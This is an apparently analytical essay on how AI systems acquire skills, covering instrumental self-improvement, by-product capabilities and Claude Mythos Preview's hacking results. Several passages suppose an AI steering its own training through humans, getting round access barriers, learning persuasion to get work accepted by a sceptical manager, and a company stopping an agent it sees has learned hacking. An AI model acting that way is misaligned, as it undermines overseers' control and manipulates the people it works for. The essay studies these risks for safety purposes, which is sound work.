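With N points, the typical error is proportional to 1/√N, so using four times as many points halves it. A system trained on the mathematics of 1940 would have seen hardly anything like this method. It would have had to invent it and then get good at it, such as by learning how to choose the points and how many are enough.

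Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method in 1946, after the first atomic bombs, so the bombs can't have depended on it. The other example from the Manhattan Project, the mathematics of shock waves, fits better because the plutonium bomb worked by implosion.

They also describe how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. Some squid have nerve fibres so large that an experimenter can put electrodes inside them. Knowing this made possible a new experimental technique that led to the discovery. Nobody planning the research at the start could have listed everything the researchers would need to learn.

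People could decide what the system learns, but Barnett and Gillen expect this to be slow. A supervisor would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's abilities, and some skills look useful only in hindsight. Barnett and Gillen think the system can identify what it lacks much faster because it is doing the work itself. They may be overestimating it, since a system can be very capable and still judge its own weaknesses badly.

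A compromise would be for the system to tell people what to train it on next. Barnett and Gillen argue that if people agree without really understanding the problem, the system is still directing its own learning and "using the human as a puppet". They think this is the most likely result of a naive attempt to keep people involved, although people could at least refuse lessons that looked obviously harmful. This possibility also weakens Drexler's separation between learning and doing, because a system that cannot change its own parameters could still gain skills on purpose if its developers follow its advice.

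None of this applies to routine work. Barnett and Gillen say that AI that writes relatively simple code can be both economically useful and safe, because the task lacks the features that force a system to learn. An agent that adds a login page to a website is doing a task its training covered thousands of times. They put the work of an advanced coding assistant closer to the hard tasks, since it may have to track down a strange hardware fault or experiment with the memory of a graphics chip.

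Even for hard tasks, their argument implies only that a system will learn the skills the task turns out to need. These can be surprisingly social. For example, someone designing a fusion rocket may have to renegotiate with a steel supplier when the steel fails its tests. But it doesn't follow that a system working on cancer would learn to break into computers. That conclusion requires Omohundro's argument about resources, or a project that hacking would help. On this view, systems still learn only what they need, but the needs come from their work as well as from their training objective.

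### Learning without a teacher

A system that notices it lacks a skill also needs a way to improve when nobody can give it the answers, which Byrnes calls autonomous learning. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines mathematicians who spend a month shut in a building with nothing but stationery. They would come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could learn autonomously within that one game because its simulator could always detect checkmate. Proof-checking software can play the same role in formal mathematics.

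Byrnes says that this kind of progress requires producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Selection can rely on outside evidence, such as an experiment, or on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. He considers discernment essential because law, military strategy and running a business have no automatic test of success like checking for checkmate in chess.

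Byrnes quotes Quintin Pope's claim that a system can learn autonomously only if it is better at judging its own work than at producing it. Such a system can make many attempts and train on the best. If one attempt in ten is good, a batch of twenty will contain at least one good attempt about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so a system that reliably recognises good work can train on much better examples than it usually produces. Byrnes thinks this omits the important fact that people's discernment also improves with practice.

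This suggests that a system could teach itself hacking more easily than persuasion. A break-in on a test machine either works or doesn't, and a system can try thousands of times. A conversation gives slower and less certain feedback, and the other person may agree just to end it.

Byrnes thought in early 2025 that publicly available models did not yet have the full combination to any significant degree. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, but a model's corrections lasted only while they stayed in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once, unless developers included them in later training. He also points out that people 100,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today, but they made stone tools and we make nuclear weapons. If AI systems could accumulate knowledge as people have, they could become far more capable without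 anyone building a larger model.

He thinks that copying people who learn would not be enough to teach a model to keep learning. In the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he says that if someone did build a language model that kept learning, the learning would come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop, rather than from imitation.

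### What developers gain by giving up some control

The essayist Gwern argues that developers have commercial reasons to write that code. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to the idea that people can make AI safe by building only tools, which give information and leave the acting to people. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, but a person has to drive. The pressure Gwern describes comes from competition between the people who build and use AI, so despite the title, his argument doesn't require a tool to want anything.

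Part of the argument is about speed. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, automating the rest can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human supervisor takes up half the time for each decision can at most double its speed. Barnett and Gillen consider a system that speeds up research thirtyfold, which leaves people with at most about 3% of the original time. Deciding what the system should learn next could easily take up all of that time.

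Gwern also argues that systems learn better when they choose what to learn from. An image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat picture than from a random animal picture. Or suppose a system has to find the point on a scale where "safe" becomes "unsafe". It needs roughly 1/ε random examples to reduce its error to ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can test the middle of the remaining range each time. For an error of 0.1%, that is about 10 examples instead of 1,000. Few real problems are this simple, but Gwern finds similar advantages in letting systems choose experiments, decide how long to think, and even design their successors' networks.

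AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games did not contain. Gwern admits that systems that explore in this way are harder to build and can need much more computation, but expects them to do better in the end.

Language models are a partial counterexample. They gained most of their capabilities by predicting text from a fixed collection that they did not choose. Gwern acknowledges being struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after only this passive learning.

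The commercial pressure remains, however. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) still called it the next question for the field, and said that most people treat it as a matter of managing context, which means controlling what information is in the model's input.

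Giving a system better ways to learn does not give it a reason to learn any particular skill. For example, being able to request cat photographs does not make flattery more useful to a classifier.

### What has to be true of the system

Suppose a sceptical manager keeps rejecting a coding agent's patches. Becoming more persuasive would help the agent get its work accepted, but that matters only if acceptance is a goal it acts on. If it just produces the patch that best fits the request, being persuasive would still be useful, but that usefulness would not affect what the agent does.

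Some goals give no reason to improve. Omohundro mentions the goal of turning oneself off, though he considers such cases irrelevant to most real systems. But even a small goal can give a reason to improve. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32, since each check makes success slightly more certain, and if it sees no downside to using resources, it has no reason to stop. Arbital's article suggests that an agent would reliably limit itself only if its goal were achievable with bounded effort and it also counted effects on the world against a plan.

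The coding agent also needs foresight about both its manager and itself. It will write a friendlier message if it predicts that the message would work on its manager. But to practise, it has to predict that practising now will improve its later messages. An agent could practise out of reinforced habit without predicting this, but only if practice had increased its reward during training.

The system must also be able to change. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* (2026) defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes "persistent updates during deployment". Saved notes about what the manager objects to might be enough for a modest improvement. Omohundro doubts that developers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, because an intelligent system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve and might build a second program to do what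 it couldn't. But this assumes the system is already capable enough to get past the barrier, and a weaker one may not be.

Finally, the improvement has to come early enough to be useful. If an agent's job ends this afternoon and it starts the next one with a blank memory, a week of practice won't help it unless it also cares about later jobs. An agent that keeps its notes and works for the same manager all year has much more to gain from practice, roughly like the chess robot with ten thousand games to play.

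## The view that extra skills arrive as by-products of general training

On the third view, training for one task builds mechanisms that also work on others, so developers should expect systems to gain skills that their work doesn't require and that they never planned to learn. A coding system, for example, might turn out to be persuasive.

Some of these skills arise because a model learns to predict many different things. Others come from general abilities, such as reasoning, that work on tasks the training never included.

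### How much text prediction covers

During pretraining, a language model lowers its average error over N tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token xₜ, given the tokens before it. The formula gives every token equal weight, whether it comes from a sermon, a sales letter or a security bulletin. If a skill matters for a share s of the tokens and raises the log probability of each by d, learning it lowers L by s·d. Suppose understanding confidence tricks matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 50%. Then d is log 5, or about 1.6, and L falls by only 0.00016. But ten trillion tokens of text would include a billion from which the model could learn the skill.

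Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, illustrate how little text a model can need to learn a skill. Documents in the programming language Rust made up about 0.22% of their training text. Their 7-billion-parameter model was trained only to predict text, yet 45% of its attempts at Rust functions compiled, meaning that they were valid programs, though not necessarily correct ones.

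Learning to write valid Rust is consistent with the claim that systems learn only what their objective requires, because text prediction rewards it. The by-product view is more controversial when it covers skills absent from the training data.

### Evolution and physics

The usual analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. Understanding quantum mechanics did not help early humans have more children, but the human brain can understand it. Selection rewarded abilities such as tracking animals, making tools and guessing what rivals would do, and the mental processes behind these abilities also work on physics. Similarly, a network that learns to look for missing cases in computer programs might be able to look for them in contracts.

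The main objection is that evolution produced a brain that can learn, not the ability to do physics. People worked out physics later, over many generations, with much effort and for their own reasons. Gradient descent arguably resembles learning within a person's lifetime more than it resembles evolution, and an apprentice who studies only carpentry doesn't learn physics. Beetles have also been under selection for survival and reproduction for far longer than humans, yet they can't do physics.

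The objection works well against the view that general training produces finished skills, but less well against the weaker view that it produces an ability to learn those skills quickly from some examples or practice. Researchers can test the two views separately in AI systems by withholding a skill from training, then measuring how well the model performs without it and how much data the model needs to catch up.

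### Withholding a skill on purpose

Marosi and Antal trained small models on records of chess games, leaving out every game that contained a check. The training data therefore contained no examples of a king under attack or of a player's response. They then tested the models on the first check in each of about 1,500 other games. The models' highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's actual move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on all the games.

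A model could do fairly well at this by preferring moves that are usually good. To rule that out, the researchers found pairs of positions where each of the same two moves was legal in one position and left the king under attack in the other. A model that ignored the board would never get both positions right. The models that had never seen a check got both right in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models.

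So the models learned a good part of the skill without examples, but they largely missed that they had to respond to check at all. In one version of the experiment, the games still included checks, but training ignored the replies to them. One model trained this way gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model.

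Much of what the models did know probably came from closely related examples, in which players who aren't in check avoid moves that would expose their own king. When Marosi and Antal removed those examples from training as well, their estimate of how much the rest of the games contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%.

They also found a simple formula for how the contributions combine. Let f be the share of the relevant examples that count in training, and compare models that are equally good at the rest of chess. The odds of a legal escape from check are then roughly

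odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

where odds(1) belongs to the fully trained model and odds(0) to the model that learned nothing directly from replies to check. The by-product is odds(0). As the models got better at chess overall, odds(0) fell from about 13% of odds(1) to about 1.5%. General progress was therefore no replacement for direct practice, and the gap between the two models widened.

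General training can also produce almost no extra skill. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters, with matching digits to show where a ring of atoms closes. When training ignored the closing digits, the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004 and tended to add another atom instead. After two training steps with those digits restored, the probability was 0.36, so the model had evidently already learned most of what it needed to close a ring.

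Chess models also caught up quickly. The most advanced ones reached the required level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting some warm-up steps that contained none of the missing examples. As a control, the researchers shuffled the correct answers in a fixed way to make a rule that was about as hard as the real one for a new model. The advanced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the shuffled rule as the real one, so they were not simply quick to learn any rule. This strongly supports the weaker version of the by-product view, at least for skills closely related to the rest of the training.

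Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely, depending on the random numbers they started from. Larger models succeeded more often. The 2026 paper examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that some abilities appeared suddenly, when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to use for the task. A developer who trains one small model may therefore miss a skill that the same training method would produce on another attempt.

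### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

These experiments used small models, and the researchers chose the skills. The most important example from a commercial system is Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills Anthropic attributed to general improvements rather than explicit training. If Anthropic is right, a skill that many companies and governments consider dangerous developed without anyone aiming for it.

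The improvement over earlier models was large. Carlini and colleagues regularly test models on about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst failure each model can cause on a scale from one to five, where five means complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten programs. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody had known about the flaw, so the model couldn't have remembered it from its training data.

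In its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment. A few weeks later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished the company simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

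Both networks were easier to attack than many real ones, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw. On one of them, reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,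 2026), Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, twenty-one large organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use of the model to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

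The security company AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AISLE did not test whether those models could build a working exploit, and did not show that a small model could find the flaws when simply pointed at a large codebase. Mythos Preview seems to make relatively few mistakes when searching for flaws this way. In May 2026, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated as serious, and that 90.6% were real.

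AI models have therefore improved substantially at exploiting flaws, but their progress at finding them is uncertain. This counts slightly against explaining the whole skill by its closeness to ordinary programming, since programmers spend much more time looking for bugs than exploiting them. However, part of the difference may come from the measurements, because Epoch AI had no good test of finding flaws in source code that still left the best models much room to improve.

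### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had not trained the model "on security-related tasks". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, which does not rule out extensive training on fixing security bugs.

The training text almost certainly covered security, too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Public text includes many write-ups of old security holes, so although the model can't have memorized the 27-year-old flaw, its training data may well have described hundreds of similar ones.

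Even a company that tried to remove such material would miss some of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted content often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. For instance, a programmer's note on a routine update might include one sentence on what an attacker could have done with the old version. The paper also mentions that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. Some skills that look like by-products may therefore have had examples in the training data.

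AI systems' programming and hacking skills have improved at similar rates, which is consistent with a common cause. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Skills that depend on the same underlying abilities should improve together, but so should skills that companies train directly with equal effort, so the similar rates don't show which explanation is right.

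A better test would be to train the same model without any security data. Nobody has published this for a model like Mythos Preview, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a small scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method confines what a model learns about a subject to a separate module that developers can switch off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. By switching modules on and off, they could make it match the performance of any of five models trained on differently filtered data.

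If general text and code were enough to teach a model cybersecurity, switching off that module would make little difference. The experiment therefore suggests that a small model gets a lot of its security knowledge from security data. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because that model has far stronger general abilities and because knowing about security is easier than breaking into a computer.

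Mythos Preview's hacking skill probably came from a mixture of sources. Its training data included text about security because it included text about nearly everything, and Anthropic trained it on programming and long tasks to make it a good coding agent. Better reasoning probably then let the model combine its knowledge of security with its programming skill. The hacking skill was a by-product in that nobody aimed for it, but the case is weak evidence that a model can learn to hack from data unrelated to hacking.

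### Skills further from programming

General models are good at biology, which is further from programming. AISI tested models on biology questions that people with doctorates or similar experience answered correctly 38% of the time, and the best models did far better. But those models had presumably been trained on a lot of biology text, so the result mainly shows how many subjects text prediction covers.

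For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models on data from which they had removed text about parts of biology that could help someone make weapons. The models' general abilities were unaffected, but their knowledge of the removed subjects stayed low, even through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens intended to restore it. General ability evidently did not supply the missing knowledge. This isn't very surprising, because a model can't work out the results of particular laboratory experiments by reasoning alone.

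The resistance to retraining may be compatible with how quickly the chess models caught up. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of the amount used to pretrain the *Deep Ignorance* models. In their own experiment, they cut Rust documents to 3% of the usual amount for a 7-billion-parameter model. Only 18% of its Rust functions compiled at first, but this rose to 37% after they restored the documents for a stretch equal to 13% of its training, compared with 41% for the full-data model at that point. A missing subject may thus take little training to learn compared with training from scratch, but still need more data than a casual attacker would use.

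Research judgement is a better test than factual knowledge, because one might expect it to come with good reasoning. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine learning problem whose solution was unpublished. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of the five main ideas, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a shortage of time kept it from finding the fifth idea.

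Anthropic also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff, despite very strong results on well-defined tasks. The same general improvements that made the model much better at hacking therefore improved its research judgement less. The quality of the feedback is again a likely reason, since nobody can quickly score a researcher's sense of which idea to try next. By-product skills may appear sooner where training has already taught a model to use clear feedback. However, this evidence comes from one model in April 2026, and research judgement could catch up in later models.

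### Common ground with the other two views

People who say that systems learn only what they need can accept most of this. Both sides expect a system not to learn a skill if no training example involves it and no related task uses the same machinery, because gradient descent then has no signal from which to build it. The ring-closing model was a near-perfect example, at least until the missing digits came back. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this happens. It may be common for a protein predictor or a model trained only on code, but it's much rarer for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

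The by-product view and the instrumental view both imply that a capable system will probably have skills beyond its job. By-products could also make deliberate learning much easier. A planner that set out to become persuasive would have little left to learn if it had already been trained on thousands of sales letters.

The by-product view doesn't require the system to have goals, and a skill learned in training is no sign that the system wanted it. AISI's testers instructed Mythos Preview to attack their simulated networks and gave it the access it needed, so a system with no interest in hacking could have got the same scores.

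## When learning a new skill is worth its cost

A coding agent that has read thousands of sales letters may still not know how to persuade a particular sceptical manager. Learning to do so would take time it could spend programming, so an agent that plans ahead has to weigh that time against the skill's later benefit.

Suppose the learning takes 40 hours, and each later use saves half an hour of rewriting rejected patches. Let C be the cost, g the gain per use and N the number of later uses. The discount factor γ is how much each use counts compared with the one before it. The agent should learn the skill if

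g · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) > C

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the skill pays for itself after 80 uses.

An AI agent has a reason to discount future uses of a skill, because its developers may replace it. If there is a 1% chance of this after each use, γ is 0.99. Even with no fixed end date, the agent can then expect only 100 uses, worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 hours, so learning gains it a net 10 hours. If the chance is 2%, it can expect 50 uses, worth 25 hours, so learning loses it a net 15 hours. A planner can therefore be right not to learn a skill it would use, and a small change in the chance of replacement can reverse the decision.

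### Free and costly information

A theorem supports Bostrom's expectation that agents will value information. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, to answer a puzzle about why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published.

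According to the theorem, the value of free information is never negative. If u(a, Hᵢ) is how good act a would be when hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and e stands for each possible result of an observation, then

Σₑ [max over a of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and e) · u(a, Hᵢ)] ≥ max over a of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) · u(a, Hᵢ)

The left side is what the agent can expect if it observes before acting. It can't be smaller than the right side, because an agent that can choose a different action for each result can also choose the same action for all of them.

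Now suppose the coding agent isn't sure whether its manager takes any notice of messages. It thinks the skill is equally likely to save half an hour per use or nothing at all. With 100 expected uses, learning the skill without checking would lose the agent 15 hours on average (½ × 50 − 40), so it would not learn it. If a free trial could settle the question, the agent would learn the skill only when doing so saved time overall. It would then gain 10 hours half the time, or 5 on average. But if the trial took 6 hours, the agent would do better to skip it. Good acknowledged this limit, writing that his result justifies making an observation "provided that the cost is negligible".

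Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has an exact probability for everything. An agent might instead think only that the skill has somewhere between a 20% and a 70% chance of being useful. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with such imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Current AI systems may well have imprecise beliefs about how often they will need a skill.

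A skill isn't quite the same as information, since it adds to the things an agent can do, but a similar argument applies. Adding options can't make the best available option worse. This holds only if nobody else reacts to the added options. Bostrom notes that the usual model of information assumes that agents are not transparent to one another. If a company could see that its coding agent had learned to break into computers, it might stop using the agent. The skill would then harm the agent's goals even if learning it had taken no resources.

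### Why learning comes early

People do most of their learning when they are young. The economist Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, built a model of this in which a person divides time between earning money and gaining skill. Let a be what one more unit of skill adds to earnings, r the interest rate, δ the rate at which skill deteriorates, and T the date of retirement. At time t, the extra unit is worth

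P(t) = a/(r + δ) · (1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t)))

The value of one more unit of skill, P(t), is highest at the start of a career and falls to zero at retirement. A person should keep learning until another unit would cost more than P(t), so people with longer careers should learn more, and everyone should learn less as they get older.

The coding agent should behave the same way if it knows when its job will end. With γ at 0.99, the skill is worth 47.5 hours if 300 uses remain, so the agent should learn it, but only 31.7 hours if 100 remain, which is too little to justify learning it. Learning is worthwhile only if at least 161 uses remain, about twice as many as without discounting.

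In the formula, r and δ appear only as a sum, so forgetting has the same effect on learning as impatience. Suppose the coding agent has a 1% chance of being replaced after each use, and its skill fades by 1% each time because the manager's tastes change. The combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the skill is worth about 25 hours, as it was when the chance of replacement was 2%.

Ben-Porath also considered what would happen if learning faster did not make each unit of skill more expensive. People would then study full-time at first and only work afterwards. He rejected this as a description of people, who keep learning while they work. But it describes many AI models fairly well, since companies train them for a long period and then use them with fixed parameters.

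He also points out that some jobs produce earnings and skill at the same time, so nobody can separate the hours of work from the hours of learning. The same is true of an agent that saves notes as it works. If it would have had the same conversations with its manager anyway, the notes take almost no extra effort, and a few uses may be enough to make them worthwhile. The argument that learning is not worth the trouble is therefore much weaker for skills an agent can pick up during its ordinary work.

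Training can produce agents that behave roughly like this without doing the calculation. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained small networks with a memory to play a gambling game of T turns. One lever always paid nothing. The other had an average payoff μ that stayed fixed during a game but varied between games, and it usually lost money. To find out whether the current game was an exception, a network had to spend turns on the uncertain lever. If it spent n turns in this way and then chose a lever for the rest of the game, its expected total was

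−n + E[(T − n) · μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after those n turns and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate favours the uncertain lever. The first term is the average cost of learning, and the second is what the network can expect from using what it learned.

In many versions of the game, the best value of n is zero, which can be because the uncertain lever is almost never better or because its payoffs are too noisy for a network to learn enough in time. The trained networks largely matched the theory, exploring when it was worthwhile and otherwise always choosing the safe lever. Longer games made learning worthwhile in more conditions. The switch between never exploring and exploring was abrupt, and near the boundary, chance affected which behavior a network learned. When Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting points on a game where learning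 was slightly better, some never tried the uncertain lever and others learned to explore.

They found a similar pattern in a small maze. Networks with little time walked back and forth to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those with more time searched for bigger rewards whose location changed from one maze to the next. Networks trained with one amount of time in the maze did worse when given more or less. If this is also true of large models, an agent trained only on short tasks might not take the time to learn a skill, even in a job that lasts all year.

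### What an agent can afford to consider

Deciding whether to learn something also takes time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, treated thinking as an action with its own costs and benefits:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the time it takes

According to *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Liu's book, a computation is not worth doing if the time it takes outweighs the gain or if it cannot change the choice. The coding agent that was unsure about its manager could gain at most 5 hours on average from settling the question, so it should not spend a day thinking about it.

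The time it takes to consider skills weakens Omohundro's argument a little. He gives a planner a reason to consider any skill that might help, but there are many such skills. At ten minutes each, an agent would need about 167 hours to consider 1,000 of them, and would have to find 17 that gained it 10 hours each to get that time back. A sensible planner would use rules of thumb, such as looking for a better method only after the same problem has held it up several times, and so would miss some skills that it had good reason to learn.

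The same calculation covers Bostrom's exceptions to the value of cognitive enhancement. Expert advice lowers g, and the effort of learning is part of C. Bostrom adds that storing and processing knowledge can take substantial resources after an agent acquires it. If maintaining the skill took the coding agent 0.15 hours per use, its 100 expected uses would save 35 hours instead of 50, and the agent should not learn the skill.

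Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops maintaining its intelligence. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Some improvements in reasoning would never be useful. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good but together are certain to lose it money. Bostrom sees no strong general reason for the agent to remove every inconsistency, since it may never meet such a bookmaker or may refuse to bet. He also notes that an agent's goals might involve not knowing certain facts. He writes that even an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it foresaw no use for it or discounted the future heavily.

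The gain from a new skill can also be large enough to justify almost any amount of time and resources, as it would be for Bostrom's example of an AI in a position to become the first superintelligence. His exceptions therefore apply mainly to agents with ordinary tasks, which include nearly all current agents.

### Hiring a skill instead of learning it

Instead of learning a skill, an agent can also pay another program each time it needs the skill. Suppose a program charges the equivalent of 0.3 hours to write each message to the manager. The coding agent then gains only 0.2 hours per message, but it has no time spent learning to make up.

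| Chance of replacement after each use | Expected uses | Net gain from learning | Net gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (γ = 0.98) | 50 | −15 | 10 |
| 1% (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% (γ = 0.995) | 200 | 60 | 40 |

At a 1% chance of replacement, learning is better than doing nothing, but hiring is twice as good as learning. Without discounting, learning becomes better than hiring only after 134 uses, when the agent has saved more than 40 hours' worth of fees. Extra thinking, like a hired program, can substitute for learning. An agent that works out how to approach its manager each time does a little more thinking per message but doesn't have to learn the skill.

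Hiring can be very cheap for AI systems. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens therefore costs 60 cents. The previous version cost more, and Anthropic recommends cheaper models for most tasks.

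People can be better value than AI agents for harder work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what the two spend to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated that AI was better value only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These estimates suggest that an agent with a large budget and a difficult problem might sometimes do best to hire a person, though they are very uncertain and companies have since released stronger models.

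Being able to hire other programs supports the view that an agent won't learn a skill itself, but this is less reassuring than it might seem. If a coding agent can call on a skilled persuader, the two together can persuade people, even if the coding agent can't do so alone. An assessment of what an agent could do should therefore include the services it can buy.

Delegation also has limits for the skills people worry about most. A seller may refuse to break into a computer, and a person may report the request, so an agent trying to hack might have to learn to do it itself. If it did find a seller, it would still need to judge the work it buys, which can be difficult without some of the skill.

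### What the numbers might be for current systems

The longer a system works on something, the more chances it has to use what it learns. Researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, though METR considered measurements at that level noisy.

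To use a skill 80 times within one 16-hour task, an agent would have to use it once for every 12 minutes of human work. It might read error messages that often, but it almost certainly would not need to persuade the manager that often. Under this rule, the skills worth learning for a single task are mostly general ones that are useful throughout it. A specialised social skill would usually have to remain useful across many tasks to be worth learning.

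Tasks are getting longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original results. At that rate, tasks would grow from 16 hours to 80 in a little over nine months. In an 80-hour task, a skill that was useful once an hour would save as much effort as it took to learn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

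A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. Long tasks can give an agent the chance to reuse a skill, but they don't always require it to. A 100-hour project made up of 100 different problems may give an agent no reason to become an expert in any of them.

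An agent also has to predict which skills it will need, which takes judgement. In its November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is some reason to doubt that current models would estimate g and N well, although designing an evaluation is different from planning one's own education. Like people, they could easily learn things they never use.

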